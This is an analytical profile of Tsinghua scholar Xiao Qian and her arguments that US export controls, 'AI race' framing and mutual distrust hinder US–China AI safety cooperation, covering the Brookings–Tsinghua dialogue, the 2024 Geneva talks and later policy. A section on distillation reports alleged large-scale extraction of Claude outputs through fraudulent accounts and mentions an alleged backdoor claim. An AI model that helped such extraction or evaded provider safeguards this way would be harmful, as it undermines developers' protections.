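# Xiao Qian on US–China strategic competition and its effect on AI safety cooperation

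## Who Xiao Qian is and the dialogue behind her views

Xiao Qian (肖茜) is a scholar of international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She writes about the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI), and mostly about how it affects their cooperation on AI safety. Both governments accept that advanced AI systems could help criminals and terrorists, fail in dangerous ways or set off a military crisis by accident. Yet after a first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, they went more than two years without another. Xiao argues that US limits on technology sales to China, the habit of calling AI development a race, and distrust between the two governments keep them from working together on these risks.

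Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank on foreign and security policy, and vice dean of the university's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which works on international rules for AI. A different person with the same romanised name, the career diplomat described in the conference profile *His Excellency Xiao Qian*, has been China's ambassador to Australia since January 2022.

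The two are easy to confuse because she was a diplomat too. According to her staff biography, CISS's *XIAO Qian*, she worked for the Chinese Foreign Ministry from 2003 to 2014, with postings in Russia and the United Kingdom, and rose from third to first secretary. In 2015 she joined the staff of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, working for its Foreign Affairs Committee and helping its spokesperson's office. A second biography, I-AIIG's *XIAO Qian*, lists work at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences from the same year, organising meetings between US and Chinese think tanks. She came to Tsinghua in January 2019 and helped set up both bodies she now helps run.

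Xiao knows the Chinese system from inside but does not speak for it. In May 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China listed her among Chinese experts whose views, its editors noted, are not government policy but help shape the domestic debate. *Beyond the AI race* (2026), her August article for the state-owned newspaper China Daily, quotes President Xi Jinping's keynote speech at an AI conference and presents China as the country that wants to share AI's benefits widely. A few weeks later, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she complained that Beijing "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for its talks with Washington, which an official spokesperson would be unlikely to write. Still, her criticism of Washington goes much deeper than her criticism of Beijing, which concerns tactics. Her texts are probably best read as informed evidence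 of how people close to Chinese policy see the problem, but her arguments need checking like anyone else's.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Much of what Xiao believes about cooperation comes from one long series of Track II meetings, in which scholars, former officials and other experts talk unofficially. In Track I dialogue, governments talk to each other directly. Track II participants may report to their governments but cannot make commitments on their behalf. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the series, defended the format in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He argued that officials rarely have time to discuss a single problem for a hundred hours, but outside experts do, and governments can then pick up their ideas or walk away with "total deniability".

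The series brings together CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Xiao told the story of its beginning at a webinar in January 2025, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). In July 2019 CISS ran a special session on AI at an international security forum, and people from Brookings came up afterwards to propose a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. The first round followed that October. In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (2024), Xiao and her CISS colleague Zhu Rongsheng named the two founders as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador, and John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings. (Their essay makes him an admiral.)

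Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue on the US side, told the Brookings webinar that the founders were worried because talk of an AI arms race was already common in both capitals, yet the two sides had almost no channel for discussing it. He added that AI poses a particular problem because if each side thinks the other does not understand how AI systems fail, and so will not bother with safeguards, each has a reason to skip its own and hurry. In the early rounds, the teams therefore exchanged memos on how they thought AI could fail. After reading a competent account of the dangers from the other side, at least the participants could no longer justify haste by saying that the other side did not understand the technology.

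The practical arrangements were meant to keep the meetings going when relations were bad. Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl of the US team explained in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) that the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the dialogue. The teams met in neutral countries, or online during the pandemic, and published nothing for the first few years. Xiao and Zhu wrote that the teams kept up two rounds a year even at the lowest point of US–China relations, invited official observers, and sent summary reports to government departments. The observers and reports gave the talks a way to reach people with power, which academic conferences usually lack.

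The teams used invented cases to discuss military AI because there were few real ones and neither side would volunteer its own. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at the Hoover Institution at Stanford and designed many of the American scenarios, described the method at the same Brookings webinar. The teams began with short hypotheticals, some of which already involved AI and nuclear weapons. Later, when they could meet in person, Americans and Chinese sat on the same side and played through a conventional war in which an AI-enabled mistake threatened to cause escalation. Schneider wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, and the players discussed how to contain an accident that neither country wanted. The two teams took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most. Xiao and Zhu listed autonomous weapons, systems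 deployed in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle among the cases. They reported that experts from both countries kept returning to the role of humans in managing a crisis.

The other main product was a glossary, usually described as an agreement on 25 terms. Most likely, the teams agreed on which 25 terms mattered and on what each side meant by them, which is useful but much less than 25 common definitions. Xiao and Zhu reported a consensus on 25 terms in April 2024, but Hass and Kahl wrote in the same month that the teams had not looked for shared definitions of the first six terms they discussed, and had instead compared the definitions that agencies of their two governments already used. The introduction to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) likewise describes "parallel glossaries", one by US experts and one by Chinese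 experts, and CISS published the Chinese text separately as *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

Xiao and Zhu wrote that differences remained over how to distinguish "autonomy" from "intelligence". The American glossary defines autonomy as the ability to accomplish goals with little or no human supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings, and the intelligence of an unmanned system as its possession and use of "contextual autonomous capability". Part of the difficulty is that the second definition relies on the first, so the two ideas nearly merge. In ordinary speech, a system can have one without the other. A landmine acts without an operator but has practically no intelligence, while an AI model that only advises a general is intelligent but not autonomous. A treaty limiting autonomous weapons would therefore cover different machines from one limiting intelligent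 weapons, and two governments could sign the same text but interpret it differently. Xiao and Zhu suggested that a later project could grade weapons by their levels of both autonomy and intelligence.

The glossary work then moved from weapons to broader AI risks. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each side defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Some of the American definitions are precise. In the Brookings glossary, a risk is "catastrophic" if the event would do lasting harm to at least 20% of a country's people, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable land unusable.

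The agenda developed in the same way. The thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, dealt with how to sort AI risks into tiers, according to CISS's report (2025). The fourteenth brought more than 40 people to Munich in February 2026. According to CISS (2026), they discussed loss of control over AI systems, misuse by non-state actors, and AI's effects on nuclear and biological security. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun Chenghao and other CISS researchers, still gave the total as fourteen rounds when CISS posted it on its website on 18 August 2026.

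It is harder to say how much the dialogue achieved. Hass and Kahl reported that by April 2024 the experts had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and remain under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the nuclear principle at a meeting in Lima. Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense who leads the American team, mentioned this sequence with pride at the Brookings webinar but did not claim that the experts' agreement had caused the leaders' statement. The order of events is consistent with the dialogue having had some influence, but the two governments may also have reached an obvious conclusion on their own.

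Xiao was an early participant in the dialogue and later one of its public voices. She said at the webinar that she had been there from the beginning, and in mid-2026 she explained the series on stage beside Edelman at a UN conference in Geneva. In the Brookings podcast, Hass called her Edelman's Chinese counterpart. She did not found the dialogue, and published accounts do not name her as head of the Chinese team. At the Dubai round, CISS director Da Wei gave remarks alongside Kahl.

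Xiao told the Brookings webinar that in the first five years the teams had met their original aims of opening a channel and building understanding and trust among the experts. But political tension had limited what they could do, and each new batch of sanctions made the next conversation harder. Her later argument about governments is largely the same observation on a bigger scale. Edelman drew a somewhat different lesson from the same meetings, saying that the dialogue lasted because of "mutual interest" and in the absence of mutual trust. The two accounts can both be right, since Xiao was speaking of experts who had known each other for years and Edelman of their governments. But they differ on whether governments need to build trust before they can cooperate.

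### US export controls

The sanctions Xiao had in mind include export controls, meaning government limits on selling or transferring technology abroad. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips, which companies use to train and run large AI models, and the equipment for making advanced chips. Washington does not want American technology to help a rival's armed forces catch up, and the same chips could speed up Chinese weapons design, military AI and surveillance. In an essay for the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), Susan Thornton, a former US diplomat who favours AI safety talks with Beijing, still called it reasonable to protect the US lead with effective controls on the most advanced technology. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the same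 collection that by May 2026 President Donald Trump had held back new controls and was open to selling China the H200, a powerful chip from the US company Nvidia, while Beijing hesitated to buy it, partly for security reasons of its own. But Congress was pressing for more controls, and in April a bipartisan group had introduced the MATCH Act, which would tighten the limits on chipmaking equipment. The controls remained in place after that spring's thaw, and in September 2026 Xiao still described Washington as expanding them.

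### Her main texts

Xiao publishes most often in the online magazine China-US Focus. Her author page there, *Xiao Qian*, gives the dates of her essays, including *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) and *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026). She wrote a reply to the American participant Melanie Sisson for *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), a Brookings collection by members of both dialogue teams. The Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post published her *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026).

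Two of her texts have almost the same title. *Beyond the AI Race: Reframing U.S.-China Relations in an Age of Uncertainty* first appeared in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy collection, published in May 2026 ahead of Trump's visit to Beijing. CISS posted a copy on 12 May. China Daily published the second text, *Beyond the AI race*, on 10 August.

| Date | Text | Outlet | Subject |
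|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, with Zhu Rongsheng | China-US Focus | The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and its use to official talks |
| 14 April 2025 | Essay listed by China-US Focus | China-US Focus | US–China work on AI for developing countries |
| 9 September 2025 | Essay listed by China-US Focus | China-US Focus | The Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the "tech right" |
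| November 2025 | *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* | Brookings | Military AI and the security dilemma |
| 2 March 2026 | *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* | China-US Focus | The direction of US–China relations on AI |
| 23 April 2026 | *US-China AI race must strike a balance* | South China Morning Post | Distillation: training a model on the outputs of a stronger one |
| 11 May 2026 | *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* | China-US Focus | AI safety as a topic for the Trump–Xi meeting |
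| May 2026 | *Beyond the AI Race* | National Committee on American Foreign Policy | The language of an AI race |
| 10 August 2026 | *Beyond the AI race* | China Daily | China's role in AI and its governance |
| 3 September 2026 | *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* | CISS website | An agenda for renewed official dialogue |

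## Her case that export controls and the AI race obstruct safety work

Xiao thinks Washington and Beijing understand the dangers of AI well enough. She blames their failure to act together mainly on Washington's securitisation of AI, her term for treating its development mainly as a question of national security. A government that has securitised AI first asks how a new Chinese model changes the balance of power, instead of starting with whether it is cheap, useful or safe, as it would with an ordinary technology.

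In March 2026 Xiao described three stages in US thinking, without dating them. Officials first saw AI as a general-purpose technology useful across the economy, then as a core technology of national competition, and finally as a national security priority. For much of the previous decade, she wrote, researchers from both countries had attended the same conferences, and their companies had competed and collaborated in a fairly open market.

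In an earlier essay, *Behind America's New AI Policy*, Xiao (2025) examined the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025. She found that President Trump had changed the Biden administration's methods but kept its goals, since both administrations saw AI as vital to national security and wanted the United States to stay ahead. Trump's plan tied federal money to how lightly states regulate AI, and his administration was loosening environmental rules to build data centres at "wartime speed". The plan also called for wider military use of AI, with a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems. The continuity between the two presidents supports her later claim that securitisation is a lasting turn in US policy, since the chip controls themselves date from Biden's term. But the 2025 essay barely discusses China, and she did not make a general argument about how US restrictions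 affect cooperation between the two governments until 2026.

In April 2026 Xiao added that Washington had moved from worrying about ethics and algorithmic harm to a policy centred on strategic competition, and had merged the language of safety with that of national security. If so, a Chinese official who hears an American proposal on "AI safety" has some reason to suspect that it is about power. Yet in September Xiao counted a new US executive order and presidential memorandum on AI security among the "encouraging signs", although she noted that both placed AI safety within a national security framework. Treating AI safety as a security issue can evidently make it a higher priority for a government, as well as harder to discuss with a rival. Some AI risks, such as attacks on power grids, are security problems under any definition, so her complaint makes most sense as an objection to how broadly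 the security label is applied.

### Three faults in the idea of a race

In her May 2026 essay *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argued that describing AI as a race hides how much the two countries rely on the same supply chains, researchers and open-source software. In her view, the description also rewards speed, so governments and companies share less information and put off work on common risks. It deepens suspicion too, because officials who see any gain for one side as a loss for the other start to read even a rival's precautions as hostile.

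The US and Chinese AI industries do depend on each other. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) noted that Airbnb reportedly uses a model from China's Alibaba for customer service. He also cited an estimate that Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, account for over a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But interdependence is a weaker argument for cooperation than Xiao suggests. US chip controls hurt Chinese companies because they depend on American chips, so the ties that make a split damaging also let each government hurt the other by cutting them.

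There is a more serious objection to her point about speed. Some of the firmest supporters of export controls agree that racing is bad for safety, but think controls help. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, argued in a May 2026 policy memo, summarised by the news site Domino Theory, that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will hurry their releases and both governments will hesitate to regulate. On this view, a close race is more dangerous, and export controls reduce the danger by widening the US lead.

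The disagreement is over whether a country with a comfortable lead in AI would use it to be more cautious. Xiao's 2025 essay offers some evidence that it would not, since the United States was ahead when it began removing rules. But one episode cannot settle the question, and the United States may not have felt comfortably ahead, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised Washington with its R1 model early that year.

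### From chip controls to missing cooperation

Xiao never sets out her argument in numbered steps, but her 2026 essays contain five:

1. Washington treats Chinese progress in AI as a threat.
2. It responds with export controls, screening of investment in Chinese technology, and entity listings, which stop US firms from supplying named companies without a licence.
3. Beijing reads these measures as an attempt to contain China.
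4. Each government then judges any safety proposal by whom it would advantage.
5. As a result, the concerns they share rarely lead to joint work.

The first two steps are easy to document. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, countries it considered likely routes for diverting chips to China. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using large amounts of American computing power in overseas data centres. People familiar with Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers, told the newspaper that the company expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. The expected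 delay supports the American case that controls preserve a lead, and also helps explain why Beijing sees them as aimed at its companies.

Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quoted foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accusing Washington of overstretching national security and "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries. Such public protests are easy to make and do not prove what Chinese leaders believe in private. But some Americans openly say they want to hold China back. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in May that it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

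The Fudan analysis also suggests that looser controls might not restore much trust. In May Washington reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing. The Fudan analysts wrote that these terms raised fears of tampering and backdoors, and that accepting them could mean recognising American authority over the supply chain.

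There is also good evidence that both sides judge safety proposals by who gains from them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would put its best practices and values into AI rules and "roll those out to the world", which the Fudan analysts took as an ambition to compete over norms. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks China sees Washington's wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up.

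The last step of Xiao's argument is the weakest. In her essays, she does not say how many safety proposals each side made, refused or dropped, and she gives no way to tell how many failed because of the controls. The timing does not fit her argument very well either. After the chip controls began, the two governments held the Geneva talks, agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, let their official AI dialogue lapse, and then agreed in May 2026 to restart it. By October they had also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

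Export controls were in place throughout, so they cannot by themselves explain why cooperation began and then lapsed. The Fudan analysts date the lapse to the start of Trump's second term, when the planned second round of talks never reached the agenda. Xiao says the administration was then removing AI regulation at home, and it may have had little interest in discussing safety with anyone. Her experience in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is more direct evidence. Each batch of sanctions made the next conversation harder, though the meetings continued. The controls probably slow and narrow cooperation, but she has not shown that they prevent it.

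Some Americans go further and say the controls help. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that he doubted the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were far ahead, though he did not say how much of the American lead he owed to export controls. McGuire wants to pair narrow safety talks with tighter controls, so that the United States can write the rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group objected that Anthropic had not explained how deeper safety work could survive the diplomatic damage from "sharper competitive denial". The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, unlike McGuire, would offer to loosen the controls in exchange for a safety pact. A threat to tighten controls and an offer to relax them can both be leverage, but a government that has ruled out ever relaxing them cannot make that offer.

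### The distillation dispute

To distil a stronger model, a developer asks it many questions and trains its own model on the useful answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. Reuters noted that distillation is legal and common elsewhere, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems.

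The most specific US allegation came in February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the developers from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

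Anthropic argued that a model built by illicit distillation would probably lack the safeguards its own models have against helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. It also argued that distillation lets Chinese developers get around export controls by copying abilities that they would otherwise need far more computing power to develop. By April the White House had issued a memorandum on "industrial-scale" distillation, a congressional committee had accused China of stealing AI capabilities, and the State Department had told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

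Xiao replied in the South China Morning Post the same month. She pointed out that distillation is a widespread technique of uncertain legal status and that US firms had used similar methods on each other. In her view, Washington had turned a technical question into one of national security, which let companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide who gets advanced AI and on what terms. Developing countries would then have to accept these companies' rules or spend years building their own systems. She asked how to keep security narratives from becoming "tools of exclusion".

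Xiao's reply does not answer the main accusation. Anthropic agrees that distillation is "widely used and legitimate", and distils its own models to make cheaper versions. It objected to the fake accounts and the scale of the copying, neither of which she discusses. Her warning that the accusers have an interest in the outcome is better supported. Anthropic competes with the companies it named and supports export controls, and its announcement included no test showing that a distilled model had lost its safeguards. These are reasons to ask for more evidence, but they do not show that the accusation is false.

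Other evidence supports part of the security case. Citing more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) that military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. It is less clear how much of China's progress is due to this practice, known as distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, including better engineering and data. In November a source told The Business Times that improved defences against distillation had helped delay the Chinese company Z.AI's next flagship model, which suggests that American outputs matter a good deal to at least one leading developer.

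Later US actions make Xiao's warning about exclusion look stronger. In October 2026, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, having recently sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry condemned both actions, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The US government has a separate security reason for keeping Chinese software off its systems, but the ban does not stop distillation.

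A narrower settlement may be possible. Rules against fraudulent accounts would deal with Anthropic's complaint without treating every Chinese model as a threat. When US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended it as standard practice but said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, AsiaOne reported. It made no concrete commitments.

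### China's own restrictions

In March 2026 Xiao wrote mostly about what Washington did and how Beijing reacted. By September she was finding contradictions on both sides. Washington said it wanted to discuss shared risks but kept adding restrictions, while Beijing asked for technical talks but had published no agenda for them. She also described a cycle of reciprocal actions. US officials had restricted Chinese humanoid robots and power equipment on cybersecurity grounds, and Alibaba had banned its staff from using Claude after a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in it.

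Six weeks later, on 16 October, Beijing published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft is a better example of a Chinese contradiction than the one she had chosen. It would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. Chan (2026) reported in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that it could also restrict models with at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. At least two Chinese models already exceed that size.

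The draft controls would not cover access to Chinese models through websites and apps, or technology that developers have already published openly. A ministry spokesperson said the draft "does not target any specific country", according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Unlike the US chip rules, it would let foreign companies keep using most Chinese AI. But Beijing is also treating AI as a matter of national security, and five days later its commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching that concept.

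The draft complicates Xiao's argument because Beijing justified it on safety grounds. The ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and prevent misuse, including by AI systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. If Chinese export controls can serve safety, American ones can too, in principle. Both governments would then have to explain which of their restrictions reduce a particular danger and which mainly protect an advantage.

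### A pause before talks

In September, Xiao asked governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue". She did not make removing existing controls a condition for talks, and her wording applies equally to Beijing and Washington.

The White House has shown this kind of restraint at least once. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*, reported that it held back from adding DeepSeek to the Entity List ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi, to avoid raising tensions. In November, however, it issued the rule on overseas computing two days before the two presidents were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked to settle the matter through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly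 opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

New restrictions therefore do not always stop leaders from meeting. They may do more harm to working-level talks, where officials need permission to share technical information and a new dispute gives their superiors a reason to refuse it. This is plausible, but the November episode is not evidence for or against it.

A pause would also have drawbacks. If Chinese companies knew that no new rule could come before a certain date, they could use the time to buy chips or book computing power abroad. The word "immediately" also needs a definition, because the two governments meet often. In 2026 US and Chinese officials met in Beijing in May and in Chengdu in July, and the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. A long pause before each meeting would come close to a freeze on new controls, which is the sort of concession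 McGuire expects China to seek. A pause of two or three weeks, binding on both governments and with an exception for emergencies, would avoid most of that problem, and each side would give up little.

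## Distrust and the May 2024 Geneva talks

Xiao argues that US restrictions have created a "trust deficit", which has kept the two countries from working together on AI safety. A promise to hold back new sanctions before a meeting achieves little if the other government doesn't believe it.

Xiao gave her fullest definition of trust in April 2025, in *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (Xiao, 2025). She compared definitions from two English and two Chinese dictionaries with the usual meaning in international relations, which is a state's positive expectations about another's intentions, commitments and actions. She concluded that trust consists of credibility, predictability and reliability. She did not define these separately, but in ordinary usage a government is credible if others believe what it says, predictable if they can tell what it will do next, and reliable if it keeps its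 commitments over time.

Xiao wrote that growing distrust between the US and China made credibility "impossible to achieve", and that the early foreign policy of Trump's second term had made predictability scarce. Her point about credibility is close to circular, since credibility is part of what she means by trust. On reliability, she discussed machines rather than governments, noting that AI systems invent facts and that nobody can fully inspect how they work. The two kinds of reliability are connected, because a government that cannot be sure what its own AI system will do cannot make firm promises about it. Xiao came closer to making this connection in March 2026, when she wrote that AI systems are so opaque and change so fast that governments struggle to verify each other's intentions and fear miscalculation as well as accidents.

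### The security dilemma

In November 2025 Xiao analyzed this distrust as a case of the "security dilemma", which the American political scientist John Herz described in 1950. In this dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind and all end up less secure, even if none of them wants a conflict. Xiao listed four elements of the dilemma and matched each to the rivalry over AI.

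The first is anarchy, which in this theory means that no authority above the states can restrain or protect them. Xiao pointed out that no binding international treaty covers AI and that the major powers regulate it in different ways.

Mutual suspicion is the explanation that fits best. Xiao wrote that China's industrial plans and its Belt and Road programme of foreign investment made Washington fear for its global leadership. The US technology controls that followed made Beijing suspicious too.

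The third element is competitive behaviour in the name of self-protection. Xiao wrote here about the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, climate change, and the worldwide turn to protectionism, not about military AI programmes in both countries, which would be the obvious examples. She had already used the US controls to illustrate suspicion, and she did not mention any Chinese military programme. Herz's dilemma applies equally to both sides, but almost all the threatening steps in Xiao's account are American.

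For the last element, a loss of security for everyone, she cited the Reagan National Defense Survey and the Munich Security Report 2025, which both found a widespread feeling of insecurity. This is weak evidence about AI, because people had plenty of other reasons to feel insecure, including several she had just listed.

The theory itself also has a problem. A security dilemma arises between states that want only to be safe but cannot be sure of each other's intentions. If Washington does want to keep China behind, as some US officials openly say, Beijing has not misread anything and reassurance will not help much. The theory probably fits the danger of accidents and false alarms quite well, since neither government wants those, but it fits the contest over who leads in AI less well.

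### Whether trust has to come first

In March 2026 Xiao added a cultural explanation. In Western security practice, she wrote, governments build trust gradually "through rules, mechanisms and transparency", while Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. Working closely with a distrusted rival on sensitive technology can therefore look riskier than doing nothing. If she is right, Chinese officials will want some trust before they agree to an emergency hotline that Americans propose as a way to build it.

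Xiao gave no examples or sources for this generalisation, but there is some evidence for it. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), Beijing has declined to sign a US-drafted political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 other governments support.

But Chinese officials and scholars often ask for rules while distrust is high. In 2019 China supported 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, as Manoj Harjani noted in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. The AI Safety in China newsletter collected more recent examples in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at CISS, wanted the two governments to agree on red lines for AI in nuclear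 command systems. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed that they exchange incident reports and model-testing methods, but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that Washington alone had defined. She objected to rules written by the other side, whether or not trust came first. That objection could explain Beijing's refusal to sign the American declaration at least as well as Xiao's theory does.

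The contrast Xiao draws is at most a difference of emphasis. Some Americans also want trust first. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) put off any discussion of red lines and release restrictions until confidence-building had restored "a minimum level of trust". Xiao's 2025 plan, in turn, used the method she later called Western. Each government would first identify the areas too sensitive for cooperation, then exchange safety principles and best practices in the others, so that they became more predictable to each other and trust could slowly grow.

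### What happened in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. On 14 May 2024, about nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the US delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

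The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive". It said the US side had stressed that AI systems must be safe, secure and trustworthy. It also said the US side had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but did not specify what misuse it meant.

The Chinese foreign ministry also called the exchange constructive, according to a translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs. It said China wanted the United Nations to lead AI governance and wanted a global framework and standards with wide support. It also said the Chinese side had taken a "stern stance" on US restrictions. The two governments' accounts overlapped mainly in their praise for the tone of the meeting and their references to what the two presidents had agreed in California.

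The two sides issued no joint statement after the Geneva talks and announced no commitments or date for a second meeting. Semafor reported that US officials had said in advance that there would be no joint statement or "deliverables", so this outcome alone does not make the talks a failure. A better test is whether the talks continued, as Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, suggested in *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites 'Misuse' of AI by China*, an Associated Press report published by SecurityWeek. No second round took place for more than two years, so the talks failed that test during that time.

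### Her forecast and her later assessment

Less than three weeks before the meeting, Xiao and Zhu predicted that AI governance would get onto the agenda more easily than military AI. They also thought consensus was more feasible on governance than on military security, and they expected little official discussion of military AI, citing the coming US election.

MacCarthy and Schonander were broadly right about the agenda of the Geneva talks, which they described as focused on military applications of AI. Neither government mentioned these applications in its account, but the subject came up in some form, since The Japan Times reported that officials from both sides stressed their wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer.

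The prediction about consensus was less accurate. The only specific principle the two governments endorsed together in 2024 concerned nuclear weapons, which are among the most sensitive military subjects. They found some common ground on governance at the UN General Assembly, where both co-sponsored resolutions on AI that year, but not in their direct talks. The nuclear principle was probably easier to agree on because it was narrow and placed no burden on either country's AI industry, whereas governance, though it seems less sensitive, includes the question of who writes the rules.

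Xiao does not seem to have published any comment on the talks in the weeks that followed. On 31 May she was in Geneva for a panel during a UN summit on AI, where she warned that geopolitical tensions might divide AI development, according to CISS's *Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao Attend the AI for Good Global Summit* (2024). The centre's report of her speech does not mention the talks. Her co-author Zhu called the meeting a significant step at the time but said US efforts to contain China had made dialogue harder, according to the China Daily article *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024).

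Xiao gave her fullest known assessment of the Geneva talks in her April 2025 essay on trust. She wrote that both sides had judged the talks positively but had wanted to discuss different things. The Chinese side emphasised AI development, fairness, the role of the UN and its objections to US trade restrictions, while the Americans emphasised safety and what she called "so-called misuse of AI by China". No second meeting had been scheduled by then. She noted that the Biden administration had tightened its export controls since the talks and that the new trade war had made matters worse.

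Xiao's account follows the two official statements closely and adds little. She records that China objected to the trade restrictions at the meeting, but not what it wanted done about them. According to China-US Focus, the Chinese officials wanted Washington to reverse its limits on technology transfers and proposed joint research projects instead. The Americans were unlikely to agree to either in a meeting about safety. They came with their own complaint about Chinese misuse of AI, but that at least concerned AI risk. Xiao treats the restrictions as a reason the talks led nowhere and does not ask whether raising them there used up time and goodwill.

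### The wrong people in the room

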